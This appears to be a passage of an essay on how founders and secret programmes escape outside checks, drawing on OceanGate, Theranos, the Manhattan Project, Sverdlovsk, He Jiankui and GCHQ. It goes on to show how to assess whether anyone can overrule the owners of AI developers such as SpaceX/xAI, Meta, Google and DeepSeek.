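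Rush relied instead on sensors that detected cracking sounds and measured how far the hull deformed. On 15 July 2022, as Titan surfaced from its 80th numbered dive, those aboard heard a loud bang. Rush attributed it to the hull shifting in its frame. OceanGate plotted the sensor readings against time and carried on diving. When NTSB investigators later plotted the same readings against depth, a standard method, they saw that the hull responded differently to pressure after that dive, probably because layers of the carbon fibre had separated. An outside engineer could have found the change using the data OceanGate already had.

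By the 2023 season the company had no director of engineering who could block the expedition again. The Coast Guard board believes Rush left the post empty for this reason, but the company was also short of money and had asked staff to postpone their pay, which makes his motive less certain. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four others on board.

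Rush risked his own life in the hull, so he presumably believed it was safe. He was also willing to mislead people about the evidence. The company counted the scrapped hull's 49 dives as part of Titan's record, which made the new hull seem far better tested than it was. A founder can sincerely believe a product is safe and still misrepresent the evidence for it, so a founder's willingness to share the danger is poor evidence that the danger is small.

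The two American investigations emphasize different causes. The NTSB gives inadequate engineering as the probable cause, with weak regulation and the misread sensor data as contributing factors. The Coast Guard board adds the firings and the fear of being fired. Employees disagreed about the culture. Some described frequent safety meetings and said managers encouraged them to speak up, while others said the company ignored concerns about the design. Both accounts can be accurate, because the staff who praised the last expedition's safety were thinking mainly of hazards such as small-boat transfers. An assessor who hears that a company holds regular safety meetings should ask whether anyone there can question the product itself.

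All this came out only after five people died. Investigators then heard 26 witnesses in public and obtained the sensor data, the inspection report, and a recording Rush had made of the argument with Lochridge. Nearly all of that evidence was at least eleven months old by the time of the implosion, and some was more than five years old.

### Theranos: control and secrecy

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a device that could run laboratory tests on a drop of blood. She held a majority of the votes, so the directors could advise her but could not outvote her as shareholders. In 2018 she agreed to give up her majority voting control in a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

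They were also poorly placed to know when to try. The Los Angeles Times (2018) called the investors and directors "star-studded", and the best-known directors, among them the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, had made careers in diplomacy, politics and the armed forces. Their names reassured investors. But it takes some knowledge of laboratories to ask how often a device fails its quality checks, or whether the results came from that device.

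Theranos ran most of its patients' tests on ordinary commercial machines, some of which it had modified to take small samples, rather than on its own device. It could hide this partly because of a gap in regulation. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before manufacturers sell them, but at the time it generally did not review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. Theranos kept its device in its own laboratories, so it could report results to patients before any outsider had established that the device worked. Similarly, an AI model deployed internally can escape rules written for products.

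Secrecy inside the company made the problem harder to see. Former employees said management discouraged teams from comparing notes, so people who knew about a fault in one part of the system often knew little about the rest. Theranos cited trade secrets when dealing with outsiders. Holmes testified at her trial that she had not disclosed the modified machines because company lawyers had advised her to protect the modifications, which a larger manufacturer could easily have copied. That might justify keeping the engineering details from a competitor, but not hiding from investors and business partners that most of the tests ran on other companies' machines.

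### Theranos: who warned, and what ended it

Erika Cheung, a young laboratory employee at Theranos, later testified that the company's device often failed its quality checks and that staff would discard inconvenient readings so that it passed. Her colleague Tyler Shultz, a grandson of board member George Shultz, was worried about proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples sent by an outside body to show that its results are accurate. For these tests, Theranos reported results from commercial machines, although it used its own device for some patients. In 2014 Shultz described the practice to New York State's health department under a false name, and an official replied that it sounded like cheating.

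Tyler Shultz also raised his concerns with Holmes, and got a scornful reply from her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. Both employees resigned that spring. They each also spoke to George Shultz, a director and Tyler's grandfather. Even this direct route to the board failed, because he trusted Holmes more than his own grandson. When the company suspected in 2015 that the two former employees were talking to a journalist, its lawyers threatened them with legal action. Tyler's parents spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on his defence.

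In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. Its inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, later that month. In January 2016 the agency reported that some of the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos then voided two years of results from its device. In July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. She kept her majority of the votes and remained chief executive, because the agency had power only over the laboratory.

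The press was investigating at the same time, and both journalists and inspectors depended on former employees for a reason to look. Theranos's decline began with Wall Street Journal reports in 2015, according to the Oman Observer's *Theranos and its founder settle US fraud charges* (2018). The inspectors could enter the laboratory and read its records, which journalists could not, but the newspaper could inform investors and patients immediately.

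The financial regulator acted last, charging Theranos, Holmes and Balwani with raising more than $700 million through false statements. The Guardian's *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'* (2018) notes that Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients.

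Cheung and Shultz had concrete evidence by early 2014, but the laboratory kept its certificate until mid-2016. Holmes could ignore the warnings because nobody could remove her, but that was only one cause of the delay. New York's health department also received a warning in 2014, and the device stayed in use. OSHA likewise did nothing with Lochridge's complaint. Outside bodies need both the staff and the legal duty to follow up on warnings.

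### What two failures can prove

These cases are good evidence of how a founder can disable a check. The founder can control what directors hear, dismiss the person whose approval is required, leave the post empty, sue or threaten former staff, and keep the product in a category that regulators do not inspect. These methods are specific enough to look for in other companies, and the owner of an AI developer could use most of them.

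These cases are very poor evidence of how often this happens. OceanGate and Theranos are famous because they failed, while founders who overrule their engineers and turn out to be right rarely face a public inquiry. Many founder-controlled companies have no such record. Companies without a dominant owner can also mislead their overseers. Boeing had no controlling shareholder when two of its employees deceived the US aviation regulator about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. That system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

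Submersibles offer a small comparison group. The NTSB lists ten that could carry people to 4,000 metres in 2023. Nine were classed or built to a military standard. The tenth, Titan, was neither, and it imploded. If classing made no difference and one of the ten was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that it would be Titan. Classing was also not the only difference, since Titan had a hull of unusual shape and material and was the only one of the ten that carried passengers. The list covers only vessels that were still active, so it would omit a classed vessel lost earlier.

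Clean records can also mislead, by making the risk look smaller than it is. A survey of founder-controlled companies at the end of 2022 would have counted OceanGate among those without a disaster, since Titan had carried customers to the Titanic two summers in a row. A survey in 2014 would have counted Theranos, then valued at $9 billion, as a success. Some companies with clean records today may have disabled their checks and been lucky so far, but how many is unknown.

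The example lab shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose its founder fires an engineer who objected to a launch and then refuses to admit a vetted inspector. Suppose also that one in ten owner-dominated developers is hiding a serious danger, and that 60% of those would do both. If 5% of the safe developers would also do both, the chance that the lab is hiding a danger rises from 10% to 57%. If 40% of the safe ones would, because founders are often impatient with critics and inspectors, the chance rises only to 14%.

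OceanGate and Theranos make it plausible that a developer with something to hide would behave this way, but they don't show how many safe developers do the same. To estimate that, a researcher would have to choose a group of founder-controlled companies before knowing how they turned out, record how each one treated its objectors and inspectors, and wait for the outcomes. Meanwhile, an assessor who sees both signs at the example lab has good reason to insist on an inspection but not enough evidence to conclude that the model is dangerous.

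## Secret research programmes and what escaped them

OceanGate and Theranos sold to the public, so outsiders were likely to notice their failures eventually. A research programme has no customers and can stay hidden for longer. Governments run some of the most secret programmes.

Outsiders might want to check a secret project's technical work, including whether a calculation is right and whether an experiment supports the researchers' conclusion. They might also want to review its purpose by asking whether anyone should do the work at all, how much risk is acceptable and who decides. A closed group can be good at checking its technical work, but it is badly placed to review its own purpose, because most of its members accepted that purpose when they joined.

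### The Manhattan Project: could a bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the US government during the Second World War. In 1942, before its laboratory at Los Alamos existed, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to discuss whether such a bomb was possible. They included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). According to the traditional account, they quickly decided that a fission bomb was possible and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off nuclear fusion.

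If a bomb could start fusion in hydrogen, it might also start it in the nitrogen of the air. Teller raised the possibility that the reaction would then spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. Bethe soon found mistaken assumptions in Teller's calculations, but the worry persisted, and Konopinski studied it in detail. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946.

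Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from the reaction than it loses. The main loss is radiation from fast electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Wherever the three physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made the fusion more likely to spread. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed fusion happened about as often as the size of the nuclei allowed.

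Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material completely to heat a large enough volume of air, a sphere nearly 60 metres in radius, to that temperature. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, most of which did not fission.

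*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* draws attention to the report's closing caveats. Konopinski and his colleagues allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. By then the project had already tested a bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico, in July 1945, relying on earlier versions of the calculation.

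The people involved seem to have trusted those versions. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". Hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

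This closed group was unusually good at finding errors. It included many of the world's best physicists, who had made their reputations elsewhere and did not depend on Teller or Oppenheimer for their careers. Groves wanted to restrict what staff knew about each other's work, but Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos where scientists could hear about that work and criticise it.

Such groups still make mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American weapon designers, several of them from the same circle, expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The calculation about the atmosphere had a much larger margin for error, but the people who checked it could also have overlooked something.

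### Who decided how much risk was acceptable

Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, later described the decision to the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that he would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts this account, because it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which is not a probability. Calculating a probability would have required an estimate of the chance that the physics was wrong, and the report contains none. Compton may have misremembered, or Buck may have misunderstood him. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton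 also said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests that he would have accepted almost no risk.

If the figure was real, a three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Physics can't settle whether building the bomb before Germany did justified that risk. The answer might also have changed by July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May. If Compton's account is right, a handful of insiders set the limit for everyone else, and no outsider could dispute it because none knew it existed.

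### Objections to using the bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at Compton's laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They expected such an attack to start an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They also warned that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War.

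Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. It asked four scientists, including Compton, Fermi and Oppenheimer, to consider alternatives. They could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and added that they had no special competence in political and military questions. The government therefore considered the Franck group's main proposal, but referred it to people who were running the project.

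Leo Szilard, another of the seven, then organised a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed it, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required, and Groves's office held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army classified it as secret.

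A physicist who found a mistake in a calculation could expect a reply, but nobody in authority had to answer the critics who proposed a demonstration of the bomb. Those critics may have been wrong, since historians still disagree about whether a demonstration would have worked. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Security officials suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

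Most of Congress also knew nothing. In 1944 officials briefed seven of its leaders to keep the money coming. Truman had come across the project in 1943 while running a Senate inquiry into war spending, but he left it alone at Stimson's request. He received a full briefing only after becoming president in April 1945. By that summer Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, independently passed on secrets too. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in 1949.

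The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, which the United States was fighting, but largely failed against the Soviet Union. That failure gives some support to Kokotajlo's claim that hiding an AI project from a rival government achieves little. Keeping the secret from elected representatives was easier, because they had no spies in the laboratory and could be persuaded, as Truman was, that asking questions was unpatriotic.

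### Sverdlovsk: a false account that lasted over a decade

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept and expanded its own programme for decades, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Because the programme's purpose was illegal, the state was hiding it, and when something went wrong it had to hide the accident too.

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988, two Soviet physicians visited the United States and presented the official version in detail, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. Several American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Outside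 experts can be misled, at least for a time, if they see only evidence selected by the people keeping the secret.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to take a team to the city. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe how they worked around the loss of the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used:

- a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families;
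- interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors;
- names and dates on gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims;
- notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies.

Together these identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. The autopsies showed how the disease had entered the body. Meselson (1993) had already reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims inhaled the spores, which infected meat would not easily explain.

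The team then mapped where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients (not the same 66 as the dead), and placed 60 of them in a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five of the 60 lived and worked outside the zone but were reservists who had attended classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

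Finally, the researchers checked wind records from the city's airport. The wind blew along this line for most of 2 April but in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. They concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. They estimated that the amount released could have been as little as a few milligrams and was probably less than a gram.

A prompt warning would probably have saved lives. Fatal cases most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. If the facility had told them on 2 April, they could have given antibiotics to people downwind before most cases began. Instead, posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at checkpoints. Health teams did take some useful measures, giving antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinating about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible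 in the district.

Meselson and colleagues could show where and when the spores escaped, but not how they escaped or what the facility was doing with them. Outsiders depended on people who had worked in the programme for that information. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described how large the programme was, which helped the British and American governments press for visits to Soviet laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, moved to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that workers at Compound 19 had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without it. He had heard this from colleagues, so it is weaker evidence than the map.

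Boris Yeltsin was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and Russia's president by 1992, when a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause for the anthrax outbreak. The chairman of his own committee on the subject soon expressed doubt. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World* reports that Russia still treats the matter as an open question.

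### He Jiankui: dozens of people knew

In November 2018 Dr He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose DNA he had edited. Dr He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The girls' father had HIV, but a routine laboratory step had already removed the risk of his passing it on at conception. Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to later generations, and most scientists thought it far too early to try such editing in people.

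Dr He had no secret state programme behind him, so he had to get past the ordinary checks. His March 2017 application for ethical approval carried the signatures of seven members of a hospital's ethics committee. The chairman had once been a director of Dr He's company, according to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first* (2019). The hospital denied that the committee had ever met to discuss the application and suspected forgery.

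Investigators for Guangdong province agreed that the certificate was fake. They also found that Dr He had sent other people to take the volunteers' blood tests, because China doesn't allow people with HIV to have assisted reproduction (Xinhua, *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies*, 2019). The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited, according to the court findings in South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The consent form called the project "AIDS vaccine research", so it is doubtful that the parents fully understood it either.

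Dr He was much more open with colleagues abroad. His publicist later listed about 60 people outside the project who had known or suspected what he was doing. Science found that their reactions varied widely:

- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised Dr He's company, told him by email that he was risking the child's health. He added that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this".
- Stephen Quake of Stanford, Dr He's former supervisor, had discouraged the plan and urged him to get ethical approval. When he heard about the pregnancy, he called it "quite an achievement".
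- Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, spent more than half an hour telling Dr He that the plan was wrong.
- Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised Dr He's doctorate, attended a meeting where couples discussed consent. He told AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) that he had worked with Dr He on the project.

None of the 60 told the public, and there is no sign that any told a regulator. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, lists the reasons they gave. Some were unsure that Dr He would go ahead or thought they had dissuaded him, some felt bound by confidentiality, and many pointed out that no global body existed to receive a report.

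Porteus gave all three reasons in Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018). He said that scientists need to be able to trust each other with confidences, that Dr He had claimed to have ethical approval, and that he still didn't know what the right step would have been. He mentioned calling reporters, going public himself or contacting people in China. He regretted not having at least consulted a senior colleague.

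In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, the law professor Henry Greely (2019) thinks that people who knew about the CRISPR babies experiment should have spoken up. He is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report dangerous research, but he sees serious difficulties. A scientist who reports a colleague may lose collaborators or face a lawsuit, and whoever receives the reports will have to separate real dangers from complaints motivated by grudges. A rule would also have to define how strong a suspicion must be, and whether it covers unethical work or only illegal work.

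In *Making sense of it all*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) go further and call the confidants complicit to some degree, because the experiment stopped as soon as the public heard about it. The dates suggest that an earlier report could have mattered. Porteus learned of the plan in January or February 2018, and by April Dr He was telling confidants that a woman was pregnant. A second woman was still in early pregnancy in November, so even a report that summer might have prevented the third birth. It is uncertain whether Chinese officials would have acted on a foreign scientist's email.

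The secret project came to light when a reporter from MIT Technology Review found Dr He's entry for it in an official Chinese register of clinical trials. After Dr He showed his data at a conference that week, scientists in Massachusetts and Australia quickly found problems. He had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and he might have created versions of the protein that no human had ever had. Reviewers could have raised such problems before he implanted an embryo.

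In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted Dr He of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues also pleaded guilty and received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

The inquiries were secretive too. The provincial investigators published no evidence and did not give their names, and the trial was closed to the public. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and the ethicist William Hurlbut, who had also talked with Dr He at length, but it did not release the details of its review. Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* reports the university's finding that the three had expressed serious concerns to Dr He. Dr He's university and the Chinese health ministry both said they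 had known nothing, and outsiders have little way to check this.

### A secret programme that got it right

Secret research can also be sound. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. In this method, now called public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis proposed the idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards.

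American academics published the same two methods in 1976 and 1977, without knowing about the British work. GCHQ disclosed that work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died (*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998). Whitfield Diffie, one of the American inventors, accepts the British as parallel inventors (*Going to war over prime numbers*, Times Higher Education).

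Outsiders independently reached the same results, which is strong evidence that the secret work was correct. GCHQ needed very few people to check it because the mathematics is short, and a competent colleague can verify that an encrypted message decrypts properly. It is harder to know that nobody can break the code, and confidence in that has come largely from decades of failed public attempts.

Because it was secret, the British work contributed nothing to the commercial systems that now protect online shopping and banking. Those systems grew out of the American publications. If the academics had not rediscovered the methods, the public might have had to wait until 1997 for them. GCHQ may have had good intelligence reasons to delay publication, but nobody outside government could weigh those reasons against the benefits of publishing.

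### Comparing the cases

| Programme | Who kept the secret | From whom | Who checked the technical work | Who could challenge the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The US government | Enemies, the Soviet Union, the public and most of Congress | Many leading physicists, who argued freely | Staff, through their own superiors |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Soviet state | Other governments, residents and local doctors | Insiders; how well is unclear | Hardly anyone outside the leadership |
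| Gene-edited babies | One scientist and his team | Regulators, hospital doctors and the public | The team, and confidants who saw little of the data | Confidants, in private |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ | Everyone outside the intelligence agencies | A few mathematicians | Officials inside government |

Technical checking worked best at Los Alamos, where a large group of experts could contradict each other, and at GCHQ, where the work was easy to verify. Dr He's team had neither advantage. A developer testing a frontier model has a harder task than Los Alamos or GCHQ had, because it has no short proof to check and no established physics from which to calculate a margin of safety.

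In all four cases, the programme's purpose was hard to challenge, and adding experts did not make it easier. The Manhattan Project had thousands of scientists, but the objectors among them could reach the president only through officials who wanted the project to continue. Secrecy also delayed public correction, by about 13 years at Sverdlovsk and by well over a year in Shenzhen. The secrets in all four cases eventually came out, and programmes that are still secret might look better or worse.

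The silence of Dr He's confidants favours the lower of the two earlier estimates for the example lab, which gave each insider a 5% chance of reporting a danger, or 1% if fear or loyalty held them back. If 60 people each had an independent 5% chance of reporting, all would stay silent only about 5% of the time. With a 1% chance each, all would stay silent about 55% of the time. The comparison is rough, because some of the 60 only suspected what was going on and none worked for Dr He. Lab employees know more than they did and may have somewhere to report it, but they also have jobs to lose.

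An assessor visiting the lab should therefore ask for evidence that both the technical work and the model's purpose are being checked. Records of staff disputing a test result, and of someone changing the test because of it, would suggest that the technical checking works. To see whether the purpose is checked, the assessor should look for outsiders who know about the model and have had the chance to argue against building or using it. If all 20 people who know about the model work for the founder, its purpose has had no outside check.

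## How to tell who can overrule the owner

When someone at the example lab objects to its strongest model, an assessor needs to know whether anyone could overrule the founder. No single document gives the answer. A listed company's prospectus shows who holds the votes, and its charter and bylaws set out what those votes can do. Unlisted companies publish much less. An assessor can take five steps, in this order:

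1. Count the votes, starting with the company at the top of the corporate chain.
2. Find out who appoints and removes the directors and the chief executive.
3. Read the charter and bylaws for limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals.
4. Ask whether any independent body can stop a training run or a release.
5. Ask who controls the money, the computing power and the loyalty of the staff.

The first four steps establish who has the legal power to overrule the owner. The fifth is necessary because people with that power may be unable to use it, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

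### Counting the votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's equity in ten-vote shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The ratio of the founder's votes to everyone else's is 10*e* to 1 − *e*, so the founder has a majority when 10*e* is greater than 1 − *e*. This requires owning more than 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%. The founder's share of the vote is 10*e*/(1 + 9*e*), which is 81% for the example lab's founder, who owns 30% of the equity, as calculated before.

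| Founder's share of the equity | Share of the votes at ten votes a share | Share of the votes at twenty votes a share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 9.1% | 50% | 67% |
| 13% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 71% | 83% |
| 30% | 81% | 90% |

The lab's founder could sell more than two-thirds of the stake and keep a majority of the votes, as long as the shares sold dropped to one vote each and the rest kept ten. The lab could also raise a lot of money while the founder kept control. For every 100 existing shares, it could issue almost 230 new one-vote shares before the other shareholders matched the founder's 300 votes.

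The formula overstates a founder's power if other people hold ten-vote shares too. A founder with 10% of the equity, in a company whose early investors hold another 20% in ten-vote shares, has only 27% of the votes. But a founder can often win with less than half the votes, because many small shareholders don't vote. If the founder has 45% of the votes and a fifth of the remaining votes go unused, the founder wins 45 to 44 even when all the other votes cast are against.

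Unequal voting rights among shareholders have become common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies newly listed on American stock markets in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### SpaceX and xAI

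SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so control of xAI now depends on who holds SpaceX's votes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus from shortly before the company's June listing, puts Musk's share of the votes at about 82.4% after the offering. It also gives higher figures, 85.1% before the offering and 84.4% after it, which include 350 million ten-vote shares that he could acquire by exercising options.

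Musk's share of the equity is much smaller. A Reuters article in TechCentral put it at 42.5% before the listing. That figure appears to leave out 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but will fully own only if he and the company meet certain conditions. With those, he would hold about 46% of the shares after the offering.

For the second step, the ten-vote shares, called Class B, matter more than the overall vote count. Musk holds more than nine-tenths of them. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a nine-member board. All shareholders together elect the rest, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. Only a majority vote of Class B can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive.

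Musk's control of SpaceX goes further than ordinary founder control because the directors cannot dismiss him without his consent. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling owners rely on their power to replace the board. In that usual arrangement, directors who were willing to lose their seats could at least dismiss the founder and force a public dispute.

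The Class B rights could also outlast Musk's majority of the overall vote. A Class B share generally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner sells it, so each sale shrinks the class. Other people hold roughly 480 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could sell about nine-tenths of his own and still hold most of the class. If he had also sold his ordinary shares, he would then own less than 4% of the company, but he could still choose five directors and veto his own removal. *Public Company, Private Control* (Epstein, 2026) cites an essay in which Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel give a similar warning. Class B shares also keep their extra votes if Musk transfers them to relatives or certain trusts.

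SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one person holds more than half the votes. It therefore does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which overseers of public pension funds objected that Musk would have these exemptions while also serving as chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer.

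The third step turns up several restrictions on shareholders:

- Anyone who wants to sue on the company's behalf must hold 3% of its shares, alone or with others. At the offer price of $135, that is about $53 billion worth.
- Shareholders give up jury trials, and can bring class actions only if the company agrees.
- Disputes go to a specialist Texas court. If another court refuses to send a case there, it goes to private arbitration, and any related court filings stay sealed as far as the law allows.
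- Under Texas law, a shareholder suing a director or officer must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.
- To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. The shareholder must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support.

A reckless decision to release a dangerous model would probably not meet the Texas standard unless someone had knowingly broken the law. The last rule means that every proposal has to go to Musk, because everyone else has less than 18% of the votes. By contrast, a shareholder proposal challenging him at Tesla won 49% of the vote in November 2025, according to TechCentral. SpaceX warns that courts might refuse to enforce some of its restrictions, so an assessor should check for later rulings.

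SpaceX's rules on votes and directors give no independent body the power to stop a training run or a release. The White House accord calls for board committees, but at SpaceX these would be an independent check only if Musk couldn't replace their members.

SpaceX is also unusually independent in practical terms. It raised about $85.7 billion from its listing, by Epstein's account, and it has enough computing power to rent some to a competitor. Unhappy investors can sell, but the law professor Ann Lipton told Reuters that most fund managers would find it hard not to own such a large part of the market. Musk still needs skilled staff, and other developers would gladly hire them, so a mass departure is probably the strongest pressure anyone inside the company could put on him.

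### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta would give him 60% of the votes under the formula, close to the 61% he actually has. He already had 60% when the company listed in 2012 (Davis 2026, *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*). At Meta, as in the more usual arrangement Bebchuk describes, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the controlling owner can replace the directors. An assessor should still classify Meta as owner-dominated, since few directors would dismiss Zuckerberg knowing he could reverse the decision.

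Google is a borderline case. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had majority control when it went public in 2004, and in recent years they have together held slightly more than half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Neither has a majority alone, so to win a vote each needs the support of the other or of many outside shareholders. Neither is chief executive, so the person running the company has someone above him who can dismiss him. This is better than control by one person, but two founders who have worked together for decades may well make the same mistakes.

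Large investors have less influence at Alphabet than their holdings suggest. Davis calculates that the fund manager BlackRock owns 6.1% of Alphabet, worth about $130 billion, but has only 2.5% of the votes.

### DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

Most of DeepSeek's outside investors have no votes, but Epstein quotes a report that a Chinese state fund invested directly in the company in 2026, with voting rights and without the five-year lock-up. The fund put in 1 billion yuan at a valuation of more than $50 billion, which would buy about 0.3% of the company. That stake is too small to outvote the founder, Liang Wenfeng. But the Chinese government has other ways to put pressure on a company, so Liang's power over his investors doesn't make him independent of the state.

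Liang also contributed 20 billion yuan himself, well over a third of the money raised, and he asked to check who was behind the funds that invested. An owner who supplies much of the capital is less vulnerable when other investors threaten to withhold theirs.

For Safe Superintelligence, an assessor can't complete even the first step from public information. The company is unlisted and has not published its voting arrangements. Ilya Sutskever is a co-founder and the chief executive, but we can't tell from this how many votes he has or whether investors can block his decisions. The assessor should record his control as unknown and ask for the list of shareholders, the charter and any agreements with investors. The fifth step is slightly more informative, because a company that plans to sell nothing for years depends on investors for money. They may therefore have considerable influence when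 it next needs to raise funds.

### Anthropic

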